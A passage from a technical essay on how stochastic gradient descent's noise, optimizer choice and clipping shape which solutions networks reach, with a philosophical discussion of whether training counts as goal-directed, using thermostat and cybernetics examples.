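When both outputs are equally noisy, the solution with the smallest fluctuations is also the flattest. In the second row, it is more than three times as sharp as the flattest solution. The gradient for the weight b₂ contains the second output's noise multiplied by a, so this noise can only be reduced by shrinking a, and b₁ then has to grow to keep the first output correct. Under this noise, the flattest solution would have a mean squared gradient of 0.73 instead of 0.20. If the first output's variance were 0.0001, the trace would be about 100, and it grows without limit as that variance shrinks.

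The third row shows that unevenness alone doesn't produce a sharp solution. Here the noisier output is the one the network has to get right, and the trace stays close to its minimum.

Earlier proofs that label noise favours flat minima still hold, but Xu and colleagues point out that they cover networks with a single output, where the noise can't be uneven across outputs. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and Transformers, solutions also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven, though the effect levelled off at the extreme. They attribute the levelling off to the very long time such runs need to converge.

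They conjecture that this could help explain why sharpness rises in language models, since common words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory keeps only the first correction in η, so it describes small learning rates, and they say the preference might weaken or vanish at large ones. The theory does not explain the edge of stability.

### Learning to copy the input

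Arditi and colleagues (October 2026) apply the same idea to a task that should be trivial. They trained two residual layers, with no activation functions, to copy vectors of 16 numbers from noisy examples. A residual layer adds its output to its input, so the two layers copy perfectly if all their weights are zero. Infinitely many other solutions also exist, because the first layer can transform the vector in any reversible way if the second layer undoes it.

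With equal noise in every output, SGD led to first layers that rotated or reflected the vector without stretching it. With uneven noise, the first layer stretched each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance. A direction with 16 times the variance of another was therefore stretched twice as much, and the second layer shrank it back. The measured stretches closely matched this prediction.

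Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero but does not restore the zero solution when the noise is uneven. In a direction with four times the average noise variance, the predicted stretch is 1.41 without weight decay. It falls to about 1.31 when weight decay has the same coefficient as the noise term, and it stays above 1 at any finite strength of weight decay.

Changing how the program stores the weights has a much larger effect. When the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the network could compute the same functions, but the product collapsed towards zero even without weight decay. Setting both factors to zero is the only perfect solution where the gradient is zero for every example, however noisy the labels are, because each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor.

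Weights can collapse in nonlinear networks too. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves that in very wide two-layer networks the hidden units line up along a limited number of directions, so the network behaves like a much narrower one. The version of SGD it studies deliberately adds noise and uses weight decay, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary minibatch noise has the same effect.

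Arditi and colleagues say they do not yet understand when the modified loss predicts where SGD ends. Its predictions were off when the inputs and the label noise varied mainly in different directions. They also used a constant learning rate, no momentum, and fresh examples at every step, which leaves out much of ordinary training.

### When SGD circulates instead of settling

So far the noise has selected among minima of the stated loss. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, argue that it can also change which function SGD minimises. After a long time at a constant learning rate, the weights keep jittering, and one can ask how much time they spend in each region. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that this distribution minimises

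average of Φ − (η/2B) × entropy,

where B is the batch size, the entropy measures how spread out the weights are, and Φ is a function that equals the stated loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction.

A bowl with curvature 10 along x and 1 along y shows how Φ can differ from the loss. If the noise is equally strong in both directions and the steps are small, the weights spend equal time at points with equal loss. If the noise variance is ten times larger along x, as with label noise, the weights spread equally far in both directions, as if the bowl were round. They are then as likely to be at (0.5, 0) as at (0, 0.5), although the loss is 1.25 at the first point and 0.125 at the second. Φ and the loss have the same minimum here, but Chaudhari and Soatto argue that in deep networks SGD spends most of its time at places that are generally not minima of the loss.

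Uneven noise can also make the weights go round in loops. Suppose η is 0.05 and each random kick in the same bowl moves x and y both by +1 or both by −1. Five steps after a kick to (1, 1), x has lost 97% of its displacement and y only 23%. The weights leave the centre diagonally and return along the y axis, moving anticlockwise. A kick to (−1, −1) also sends them anticlockwise, so the loops don't cancel.

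Smooth descent on a fixed function can't follow a closed loop, because the function would have to keep decreasing around the loop and still return to its starting value. So Φ describes where the weights spend their time but not how they move.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise in three kinds of small image network and found it in only 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions. To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each one. The weights showed slow, repeating patterns and stayed correlated over long periods, unlike random jitter around a point. This is only suggestive evidence for loops, because a slow drift along a nearly flat valley could leave similar correlations.

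The theory also assumes that training has reached a stable long-run distribution and that the circulating part of the motion neither concentrates nor spreads out the weights. Language-model pretraining is unlikely to reach such a distribution, because it usually lowers its learning rate to near zero and goes through the data about once.

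## How much do these effects matter in practice?

An effect on the weights doesn't always change the outputs. In the copying experiment, uneven label noise made the first layer stretch the vectors, but the second layer shrank them back, so the network still copied its input. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that an effect exists, that it improves accuracy on new data, and that it makes a model behave differently from another model with the same loss. The theory and small experiments so far mostly support the first claim.

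### Training images without gradient noise

Many practitioners believed that small minibatches lead to accurate networks that full-batch training can't match. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with ResNet-18, a standard image network. SGD with minibatches of 128 ran for 300 epochs. Full-batch training makes only one update per epoch, so with the same settings it made 300 updates where SGD made 117,000, and it did much worse. The researchers then changed the full-batch run one step at a time:

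| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as long, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added and learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

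The new schedule raised the learning rate slowly because the loss kept spiking when full-batch training ran near the edge of stability. Clipping shortened the largest steps. The program also added to the loss the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD, computing it on fixed blocks of images.

Longer training, the new schedule and clipping closed 18.4 percentage points of the original 20.3-point gap, and by then the training loss was similar to SGD's. Most of SGD's advantage in this experiment therefore came from reducing the loss, rather than from finding better solutions among those with a low loss. The penalty and the higher learning rate closed the other 1.8 points, which removed about 30% of the remaining errors.

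Adding the same penalty to SGD gave 95.81% accuracy, within the normal variation between runs. This is expected if SGD already applies the penalty implicitly. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient left accuracy below 80%.

The program still flipped and cropped the images at random in these runs. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on those. Full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. The full-batch recipe also matched or beat SGD on three other networks and was half a point worse on a fourth, VGG-16.

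So gradient noise isn't necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, but replacing it took ten times as many passes through the data, plus extra computation for the penalty. The penalty's contribution is hard to interpret because, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests of the modified loss, an explicit penalty also changes the curvature at which training becomes unstable.

### One pass or many

With SGD, ResNet-18 trained on each CIFAR-10 image 300 times, whereas a language model usually trains on each piece of text about once. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared the two situations directly, using three networks.

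| Network | One-pass training | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for ten epochs with random alterations | A tenth of the photographs, about 128,000 |
| GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of it |

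The ImageNet runs only approximate one-pass training, since the network saw each photograph ten times in different versions. For every network, the experiments varied the batch size and compared runs after the same number of updates, averaging results over at least four runs per setting.

With repeated data, large-batch runs improved faster at first, but then levelled off and the noisier runs overtook them. In one-pass training, noise only did harm, and larger batches gave a lower loss throughout.

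Small batches still made sense in one-pass training, because an update with a batch of 64 takes one-eighth the computation of an update with a batch of 512. On CIFAR-5m, larger batches did worse than smaller ones for the same number of images processed.

Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even in one-pass training, where every minibatch is a fresh sample and the model can't overfit to repeated examples. So a preference missing from the stated loss can help in this setting, but gradient noise didn't add a useful one.

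### Cutting the noise midway

Less noise gave better results in one-pass training, possibly because the noisy runs ended up in a worse region of the parameter space, or because they followed roughly the same route as a noiseless run but more slowly. Vyas and colleagues call the idea of a shared route the golden path hypothesis.

To test this, they trained GPT-2-small with 64 sequences per minibatch for 2,880 steps (60% of the run), then switched to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted later, so the noise had delayed the model somewhat. If the noise had led the model to a different region of the loss landscape, the switch should have made little difference. When they instead switched from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, the loss jumped and then followed the curve of a noisy run. ResNet-18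 on CIFAR-5m behaved similarly.

This also tests recovery from a disturbance, like the fault that reset the weight of the one-weight network. Gradient noise disturbs every weight at every step, and raising the batch size from 64 to 512 sequences cuts the variance of that noise to an eighth.

We can see why the loss can recover so quickly from a simple bowl-shaped loss, L = ½θ². With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient noise variance of 1, θ keeps fluctuating, and the loss averages about 0.026 above its minimum. If the variance falls to an eighth, the average excess eventually falls to 0.0033. Each step removes 19% of the remaining difference between the current average excess and this new level, so less than 2% of the difference is left after 20 steps. Vyas and colleagues prove that on bowl-shaped losses with this kind of noise, the average position of the noisy runs equals the position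 of the noiseless run at every step.

A run recovers more slowly when the curvature is lower. If the curvature were 0.01 instead of 1, each step would remove only 0.2% of the difference, and along a flat direction the feedback would correct nothing. A model could therefore return to the low-noise loss curve and still make different predictions.

For this reason, the researchers also compared the models' predictions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2.

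Shortly after the noise was cut, the distance between the model and a low-noise model with the same loss was the same as the distance between two low-noise models with different random starting weights. A model that kept training with high noise was further from the low-noise model. On CIFAR-5m, the result was the same when all the runs started from identical weights.

This is good evidence that noise has no lasting effect on the predictions beyond the usual difference between two runs. It doesn't show that the models behave identically, because the distance is an average over test inputs, and complete disagreement on one input in a thousand would add at most 0.001 to it. The runs also shared a learning rate and an optimizer, so any departure from the stated loss caused by finite steps, or by Adam's rescaling of them, would affect all the runs and wouldn't show up in this test.

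Vyas and colleagues also note that the hypothesis generally fails with repeated data and on some artificial losses, where noise helps a run escape a sharp minimum. It doesn't hold for the weights themselves either, partly because reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), finds a similar pattern in a model simple enough to analyse. The network has no activation functions and learns a fixed linear map from fresh examples. Without gradient noise, it learns the components of the map in order of strength. In a two-layer network, a component with final strength s grows at the rate 2(s − w)w, where w is its current strength. If two components with final strengths of 4 and 1 start at 0.01, they reach half their final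 strengths at times 0.75 and 2.3. SGD learns each component later but keeps the order, and if the labels have no noise it ends at the same solution. The derivation assumes that the layers' weights stay aligned and balanced, but experiments without this assumption gave qualitatively similar results.

Other results for simple networks do show lasting effects of noise. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Pesme and others that noise leads to sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient is a product of weights. Li and colleagues studied label noise in a similar model. The advantage of label noise was clearest with far fewer examples than coefficients, a setting much closer to the repeated-data runs than to one-pass training.

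### Networks found by guessing

Full-batch gradient descent is also biased toward some of the weights that fit the training data, so removing the noise doesn't show how much the optimizer contributes. Random guessing has no such bias. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until the network classified every training example correctly.

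The method works only at a very small scale. Guessing labels at random would match 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an old image network, with a little over 10,000 parameters to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, from 2 to 32 training images. This network can still overfit badly, since some settings of its weights classify every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly.

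The guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by SGD to a similar loss. The researchers explain this with the volume hypothesis. They argue that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those that don't, so almost any search will find weights that generalise well. On this view, the architecture explains most of the generalisation, because it determines what each setting of the weights computes.

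For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change the weights without gradients and keep the changes that help, much like the mutation procedure discussed earlier. They report that these searches also reached accuracy comparable to SGD's. But the searches still respond to the loss, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of their work doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

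Chiang and colleagues found that guessing matched SGD among networks with a similar loss. Guessing mostly finds networks with a high loss, and they say that SGD would do much better if they compared all the networks together. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that the match came from a poor choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets by each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing reached 82.8%. With a standard scheme that scales each layer's starting weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing did not improve.

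Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as SGD classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training effectively stops with the boundary still close to some of the examples. The size of the starting weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this kind of network by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses.

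Both the architecture and the optimizer mattered in this experiment. Guessed networks were right 83% of the time without an optimizer, compared with about 50% for chance. Gradient training cut the error rate from about 17% to about 4%. Peleg and Hein found that making the networks wider improved SGD and left guessing mostly unchanged, while making them deeper hurt both methods similarly. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their SGD runs used minibatches of two, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gradient noise from the effect of following the gradient at all.

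*Deep lifts*, by Madhow and Wang (2026), gives a theoretical reason why guessing weights at random until they fit the training data can work. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the right answers, and someone picks a larger network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n training examples with weights in a fixed range. With high probability, the larger network's error rate on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the small network has width 10 and depth 3 and the larger one has width 1,000 and depth 10, this bound is 300,000/n, even though the larger network has about 10 million weights. The larger network can imitate the small one in a huge number of slightly different ways, and these fill a far greater volume of the possible weights than the solutions that generalise badly. The proof extends to training sets with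 some corrupted labels.

Madhow and Wang's theorem shows that guessed networks can generalise, but not that they do so as well as networks trained by SGD, so it is compatible with Peleg and Hein's results. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) is consistent with both. It trained a VGG network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. All of them generalised far better than a linear model, although some did better than others.

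### Language models and the choice of optimizer

Vyas and colleagues tested the effect of batch size in language models on GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards. They used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, unlike the GPT-2 run described at the start. If their results hold for larger models, developers can choose the batch size for pretraining based on cost and stability. Batch size could still affect accuracy when they fine-tune a model with several passes over a small dataset, because noise helped GPT-2-small when the text repeated.

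Each comparison by Vyas and colleagues used the same optimizer for all its runs, so it didn't test the effect of changing the optimizer. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. They want researchers to study which kinds of solution existing optimizers tend to reach, and to design new optimizers that produce solutions with particular properties, instead of judging optimizers only by speed. The linear examples in the last section show that the choice of optimizer can change the solution.

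It is harder to say how much these effects matter in pretraining. The margin theorems for Adam and Muon apply to models that classify every training example correctly. A language model can't do that, because the same context is sometimes followed by "tea" and sometimes by "coffee". The theorems therefore don't predict how models pretrained with AdamW and Muon would differ.

A direct comparison also has to control for the loss. Suppose a Muon run ends with a loss of 2.0 and an AdamW run of the same length ends at 2.1. The Muon model might answer more questions correctly only because Muon reduced the loss faster. A better test would compare the AdamW model with the Muon checkpoint from when the loss reached 2.1, and would include a second AdamW run with different starting weights. If the Muon checkpoint's answers differed from the first AdamW model's by more than the second AdamW model's did,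 that would be evidence that the optimizer had changed the model's behaviour.

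## Is gradient descent directed at a goal, and is that goal the stated loss?

A low final loss doesn't show that a training run was directed at a low loss. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by whether it is active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and predictive. For gradient descent, the answers depend on what the model trains on. The table gives them for the one-weight network that should output 6, a language model in pretraining, and a language model trained on rewards.

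The answers also depend on which object's behavior we consider. The parameters change only when the program updates them, so the table treats the parameters and the program as one object and the training data as its surroundings.

| Question | One-weight regression | Next-word prediction | Training on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purposeful, with a definite final condition? | Yes: the output is 6 | Yes, but nobody knows its loss | Yes with a verifier, doubtful with a reward model |
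| Feedback from the goal along the way? | Yes, an exact error at every step | Yes, but correct only on average | Only while the sampled answers earn different rewards |
| Predictive? | No | No | No |

Training easily passes the energy test. Under the 1943 essay's definition, an object may store energy from outside, as long as the input does not directly power the output. A training example with a large error causes a large change in the weights, but the electricity for that change comes from the computer, not the example.

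The final condition is harder to specify. If "tea" follows a context 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, training should end with those probabilities, at a loss of about 0.61. But most long stretches of real text occur only once, so nobody can count what usually follows them. If a language model's loss is 2.0, nobody can tell whether further training could lower it by 0.1 or 0.5. The essay defines the error as the difference between the present and final states, which nobody can calculate here. The program instead calculates an error for each word.

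Reward training with a verifier has a clear end point, where every answer passes. A reward model's scores usually have no upper limit, so they don't define an end point. The penalty for drift can define one, because training settles where any further gain in score would raise the penalty by as much.

None of the three cases is predictive in the essay's sense. Momentum continues the parameters' own recent movement and a value function predicts rewards, but no part of the program predicts where a moving goal will be next. The amoeba also follows its goal without such a prediction.

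### Does a slope count as a signal from the goal?

Gradient descent receives no signal from the minimum of the loss, unlike a homing torpedo, which picks up sound from the ship it is chasing. The program calculates the slope at the current parameters, and that slope does not determine how far away the minimum is. At w = 1, for example, the loss of the one-weight network and the loss ½(w − 9)² both have a slope of −8, but their minima are at w = 3 and w = 9.

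The essay doesn't require information about distance. It counts the amoeba as a feedback system although the amoeba only reacts to its source, and a bloodhound follows a trail by the strength of the scent where it is. But the animal being tracked causes the scent, while the minimum of a loss doesn't cause the slope. In the regression, the label of 6 causes both, because it puts the minimum at 3 and is part of the subtraction that produces the slope.

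The slope is a signal from the label. The essay's wording fits well if the goal is to match the label, but if the goal is the lowest possible loss, it fits only when the slope leads there. In a loss with several valleys, the slope leads towards the bottom of whichever valley the parameters are in, which may not be the lowest.

In next-word prediction, each example pushes the model towards "tea" or "coffee", and only the average of these pushes points to the right answer, 70%.

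In reward training, the signal can disappear. Suppose a model gets a question right once in 10,000 attempts and the program samples 64 answers at each step. At least one answer will be right in about 0.6% of steps. In the other 99.4%, all the answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question, although it is about as far from the goal as it can be. Similarly, a sound-guided torpedo has no signal to steer by when it is out of range of its target's sound.

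### Goals that are missing or never reached

The 1943 definition defines a goal by its relation to another object or event, so it has difficulty with cases where that object is missing. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a thesis on the history of these debates, finds this problem in the work of the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who in 1918 discussed a person hunting for a pin. The person is hunting even if there is no pin. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the cybernetic account has trouble with missing goals and with goals that a system fails to reach.

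Training often cannot reach zero error. Suppose a one-weight network has two examples with input 2, and the right answers are 6 and 4. No weight gives zero error on both. A run that settles at 2.5 still reaches the least error possible, so describing the goal as least error instead of zero error solves this case.

Defining the goal as "the lowest loss" doesn't work for a classifier that can get every training example right. Its loss has no minimum, so its weights keep growing. Perry's own answer was that the goal can be hypothetical, like a key that would fit an existing lock if the key existed. For the classifier, the hypothetical state is a probability of exactly 1 for every right answer, which training approaches but never reaches. This is a reasonable use of "goal", but it gives up the essay's requirement that the object reach a final condition.

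A run can also end before it reaches the goal. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* gives a set of rules by the biologist E. S. Russell, one of which is that reaching the goal ends the action. A rat that has satisfied its appetite for a particular food, for example, stops eating it until the need returns. The one-weight regression obeys this rule, since the weight stops changing when the error is zero. The GPT-2 run described at the start stopped after 18,865 steps because its schedule had reduced the learning rate to zero, though its minibatches were still producing errors. Russell says his rules usually hold, but not always, so this failure doesn't rule out a goal, but it does make the point where such a run stops weak evidence about what the goal was.

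### Rolling balls, roulette wheels and stopped clocks

A ball released inside a bowl also follows a slope. It ends at the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if someone pushes it. It also meets another of Russell's rules, that the same goal can be reached from different beginnings. If gradient descent has a goal because it goes downhill, the ball seems to have one too.

In 1943 the essay could have excluded the ball from purposeful behaviour at the first question, because only active behaviour could be purposeful. The ball's behaviour is passive, since the energy of its motion comes from gravity and from whoever lifted it. After a dispute in 1950, this argument no longer worked.

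Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the essay's definitions are far too broad. Under them, he observed, a motionless object counts as behaving if other things move around it. According to Nahas, he also pointed out that a roulette wheel would count as purposeful if someone attached a weight to it, and so would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Day. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on a human purpose.

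Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They held that an observer should be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying the object's structure. They gave the example of a car following a man to run him down, and asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a driver or a mechanism is steering. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on the history of feedback devices, opens with this example.

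Nahas notes that the reply widened the definition to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or the weighted roulette wheel. A ball in a bowl would presumably qualify too. Gradient descent meets this definition, but so does nearly anything that settles into a stable state.

Taylor's stopped clock is easier to exclude from the purposeful class. If someone moves its hands away from midnight, they stay where they are, whereas if a fault resets the weight of the one-weight network, training brings it back towards 3. Taylor's weighted wheel also returns after a disturbance, so testing for such a return does not exclude it.

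Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, later proposed a stricter requirement, that the variables involved in the regulation be able to vary independently. When someone displaces the ball, the displacement and the shape of the bowl determine the force that brings it back, so the correction is not independent of the displacement. In a heated house, the two can vary independently, since the room can be cold while the furnace is off if someone has cut the wire from the thermostat.

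Gradient descent is like the house because a programmer can leave w at 1 and change the label, the learning rate or the sign of the update. With the sign reversed, the same error of 4 moves the weight away from 3. By contrast, gravity always pushes a ball on the side of a bowl downhill.

This is a good distinction, but anyone who uses it to count gradient descent as goal-directed and leave out the ball has to stop judging by behaviour alone. Once the label and learning rate are fixed, the update depends on w just as strictly as the force on the ball depends on its position, and gradient descent with very small steps approximately follows the same equation as a ball sinking through thick syrup. Tilting the bowl also moves its lowest point, just as a new label moves the lowest point of the network's loss. The two differ in construction, which the 1943 essay deliberately ignored. The network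 has a mechanism that measures, subtracts and multiplies to produce the correction, and any of these operations can fail on its own.

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to calling even a torpedo purposeful. Nahas reports that Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from carrying one out. A servomechanism that replaces a ship's pilot keeps the ship on course as the pilot did, but the reason for the voyage still belongs to somebody else. Training serves the purposes of the people who wrote the loss and cannot choose different labels, so Jonas would conclude that only the programmers have a goal. The rest of this section uses "goal" in the weaker sense that applies to a thermostat, which does not choose its own temperature setting.

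### Feedback without a set-point

Gradient descent has no target level for the loss, and a critic could therefore deny that it is feedback at all. *Re SMTM*, an essay criticising an attempt to explain the whole brain by feedback loops, provides a reply. Its main example is a group of neurons involved in hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their signals make hunger unpleasant, reduce the body's heat production and affect pain tolerance. The essay readily calls this feedback control, although it finds no clear set-point, comparator or error signal in it.

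Taylor had also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal. He wrote that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. Gradient descent meets this looser definition along every direction in which the loss curves upwards.

Training counts as feedback more easily under the looser definition, but that definition does not require a reference value, so finding a feedback loop does not show that the loop has a goal. The 1943 essay avoided this problem by requiring a "relatively specific goal" in its definition of feedback.

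The biologist Daniel McShea thinks goal-directed things are guided by something larger that surrounds them, which he calls a field. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient doesn't need a plan or a picture of the food, because the surrounding chemicals can correct its course wherever it drifts.

A loss surface resembles such a field. It has a slope at every parameter setting, which explains why runs recover from disturbances and why different starting points can lead to equally good results. On this account, the data and the loss code set the direction, and the network only moves in it.

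The loss differs from a chemical field in two ways. Chemicals fill the water whether or not a bacterium is there, but the computer calculates the loss only at the points that training visits. With minibatches, the surface also changes at every step, and the stated loss is the average of all these surfaces. A ball in a bowl moves in a gravitational field, so McShea's view doesn't by itself answer the rolling-ball objection either.

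### Is a thermostat's goal 20° or 18°?

Suppose it is 0° outside and a thermostat is set to 20°. The heater supplies 9 units of heat for each degree the room is below 20°, and the house loses 1 unit for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors. At 18° the heater supplies 9 × 2 = 18 units and the house loses 18, so the room stays at 18°.

One could call 20° the goal because that is the setting, or 18° because that is where the room's temperature settles. Choosing between these descriptions requires changing the conditions, because watching the room isn't enough. At temperature T, the heat the room gains minus the heat it loses is 9(20 − T) − T, which equals 10(18 − T). A stronger heater set to 18°, in a house that lost no heat, would therefore warm the room along the same curve.

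| Setting | Outdoors | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0° | 18° |
| 30° | 0° | 27° |
| 20° | −10° | 17° |
| 20° | 10° | 19° |

Turning the dial up by 10 degrees raises the room temperature by 9. Cooling the outdoors by 10 degrees lowers it by only 1, although an unheated house would cool by the full 10. If the heater's goal were 18°, the room should have stayed at 18° when the weather changed. The heater's behaviour also suggests that its goal is 20°. When sunshine warms the room to 19°, the heater still supplies 9 units, which makes no sense if its goal is 18°. A heater 11 times as strong would bring the room to 19.8°.

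This suggests that 20° is the goal and that the house falls 2 degrees short of it. But 18° is also the minimum of 4.5(20 − T)² + 0.5T², which adds the squared distances from the setting and from the outdoor temperature, with nine times as much weight on the setting. In the terms used for training, this function would be the effective objective of the house and its heater together.

The test works only if we change something the feedback uses. In the toilet tank that *The Engineering of Purpose* describes, a float closes the valve when the water is high enough, and many tanks also have a line inside that marks the best level. Moving the float along its link changes the water level, but painting a new line does not. Similarly, a training program can calculate a test loss at every step, but if the updates don't use that loss, changing it won't change the updates.

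William T. Powers, who applied control engineering to human and animal behaviour, wrote that the arguments about inner purposes, including his own and those of Rosenblueth and colleagues, were all qualitative and had not settled the issue. He proposed instead to disturb a variable, see whether the system opposes the disturbance, and find the value at which the system holds the variable. The thermostat example works the same way.

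### Turning the dial in training

In supervised training, the labels help set the target, like the dial on a thermostat. Batch size plays a role similar to the weather's, although it is part of the training program and not an outside disturbance. If the run aims at the minimum of the stated loss, the point where it settles should shift with the labels and hardly move when only the batch size changes.

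The earlier example with two disagreeing losses behaves like the thermostat. One loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the other, three times as curved, is lowest at −1. With η at 0.1 and one example per step, shuffled each epoch, the average resting point is −0.541, while the stated minimum is −0.5. Other ways of training respond quite differently:

| Training | What changes | Stated minimum | Resting point |
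|---|---|---|---|
| Two disagreeing examples | Second label, −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.25 | −0.541 to 0.230 |
| Two disagreeing examples | One example per step to full batch | Stays at −0.5 | −0.541 to −0.5 |
| Answers 0, 0 and 10, each slope clipped to ±1 | The 10 becomes 100 | 3.33 to 33.33 | Stays near 0.5 |
| Answers 0, 0 and 10, each slope clipped to ±1 | One example per step to full batch | Stays at 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.33 |
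| One weight, decay λ = 1 | Right answer, 6 to 12 | 3 to 6 | 2.4 to 4.8 |

With two disagreeing examples, changing a label by 1 moves the resting point by 0.77, while changing the batch size moves it by 0.04, so the stated loss is the sensible candidate for the goal here. The offset is like the thermostat's 2 degrees and shrinks as the learning rate does.

Clipping each example's gradient separately gives the opposite result. Multiplying the outlying answer by ten moves the stated minimum by 30 but doesn't move the resting point, while changing the batch size does. By the same test that favoured 20°, this run aims at the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less heavily, rather than at the stated loss. The example is extreme, because most programs clip the gradient of a whole minibatch, but it shows that the test can find that a run isn't aimed at its stated loss.

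Training with weight decay works like the thermostat. The data pushes a weight toward the value that fits best, as the heater warms the room, and the decay pulls it back toward zero, as the cold outdoors cools the room. The weight settles short of the best-fitting value, and doubling that value doubles the settling point. Whether the gap is an error depends on whether the programmer wanted small weights.

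SGD can correct disturbances to a variable even when changing that variable doesn't change the stated loss. In the model that multiplies two weights u and v and trains on noisy labels, (1, 1) and (4, ¼) give the same loss because they have the same product. If someone moves the weights from the first pair to the second, full-batch gradient descent leaves them there, but SGD with one example per step slowly brings them back. By Powers's test, SGD is controlling the balance between the weights, although nothing in the code refers to that balance.

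The level at which sharpness settles, 2/η, also passes the test, since sharpness rose to the new level when Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate. The learning rate therefore affects where sharpness settles as well as the step size. But the oscillation corrects sharpness in only one direction, like a safety valve. It pushes sharpness down when it is above 2/η. Below that level, any upward push comes from descent on the loss, and on some losses there is none.

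### Which goal, then?

One answer is that training imperfectly pursues the stated loss, as the heater pursues 20°. The response to labels supports this in ordinary cases. So does the learning rate schedule, since any correction proportional to η fades as η falls to zero, while the stated loss stays the same throughout the run. The noise-cutting experiment also fits, because GPT-2-small returned to the low-noise loss curve once the noise was reduced. This answer also gives a natural sense in which a run can fail, since one that diverges because its steps are too large has failed to reduce the loss.

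The view that training aims only at the stated loss is weakest where different weights give the same loss. In the network with two equal inputs and a label of 6, raising the label to 8 moves the sum of the weights from 3 to 4. The split of that sum between the weights depends on the optimizer and the starting weights, not on the label. Anyone who holds that view has to treat the split as an accident, even though the model's answers to new inputs depend on it.

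Another answer is that the goal is the effective objective, which predicts things that the stated loss gets wrong, such as the resting point near 0.5 under clipping and the return of u and v to equal sizes. But it is too easy to construct an effective objective after seeing the result. For any resting point, say −0.541, the function (θ + 0.541)² has its minimum there, and calling that function the goal explains nothing. Taylor's stopped clock raises the same worry.

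An effective objective is useful only if we can derive it without looking at the result and it predicts what happens under new conditions. The modified loss of Smith and colleagues partly meets this standard in the two-example case, where its minimum is close to the actual resting point at both η = 0.1 and η = 0.01. But it depends on the learning rate, so the effective objective changes during a run with a learning-rate schedule. If the modified loss is the goal, an engineer who lowers the learning rate is changing the goal, and few engineers would describe it that way. Weight decay and per-example clipping give better candidates, because their distortions stay the same as η falls.

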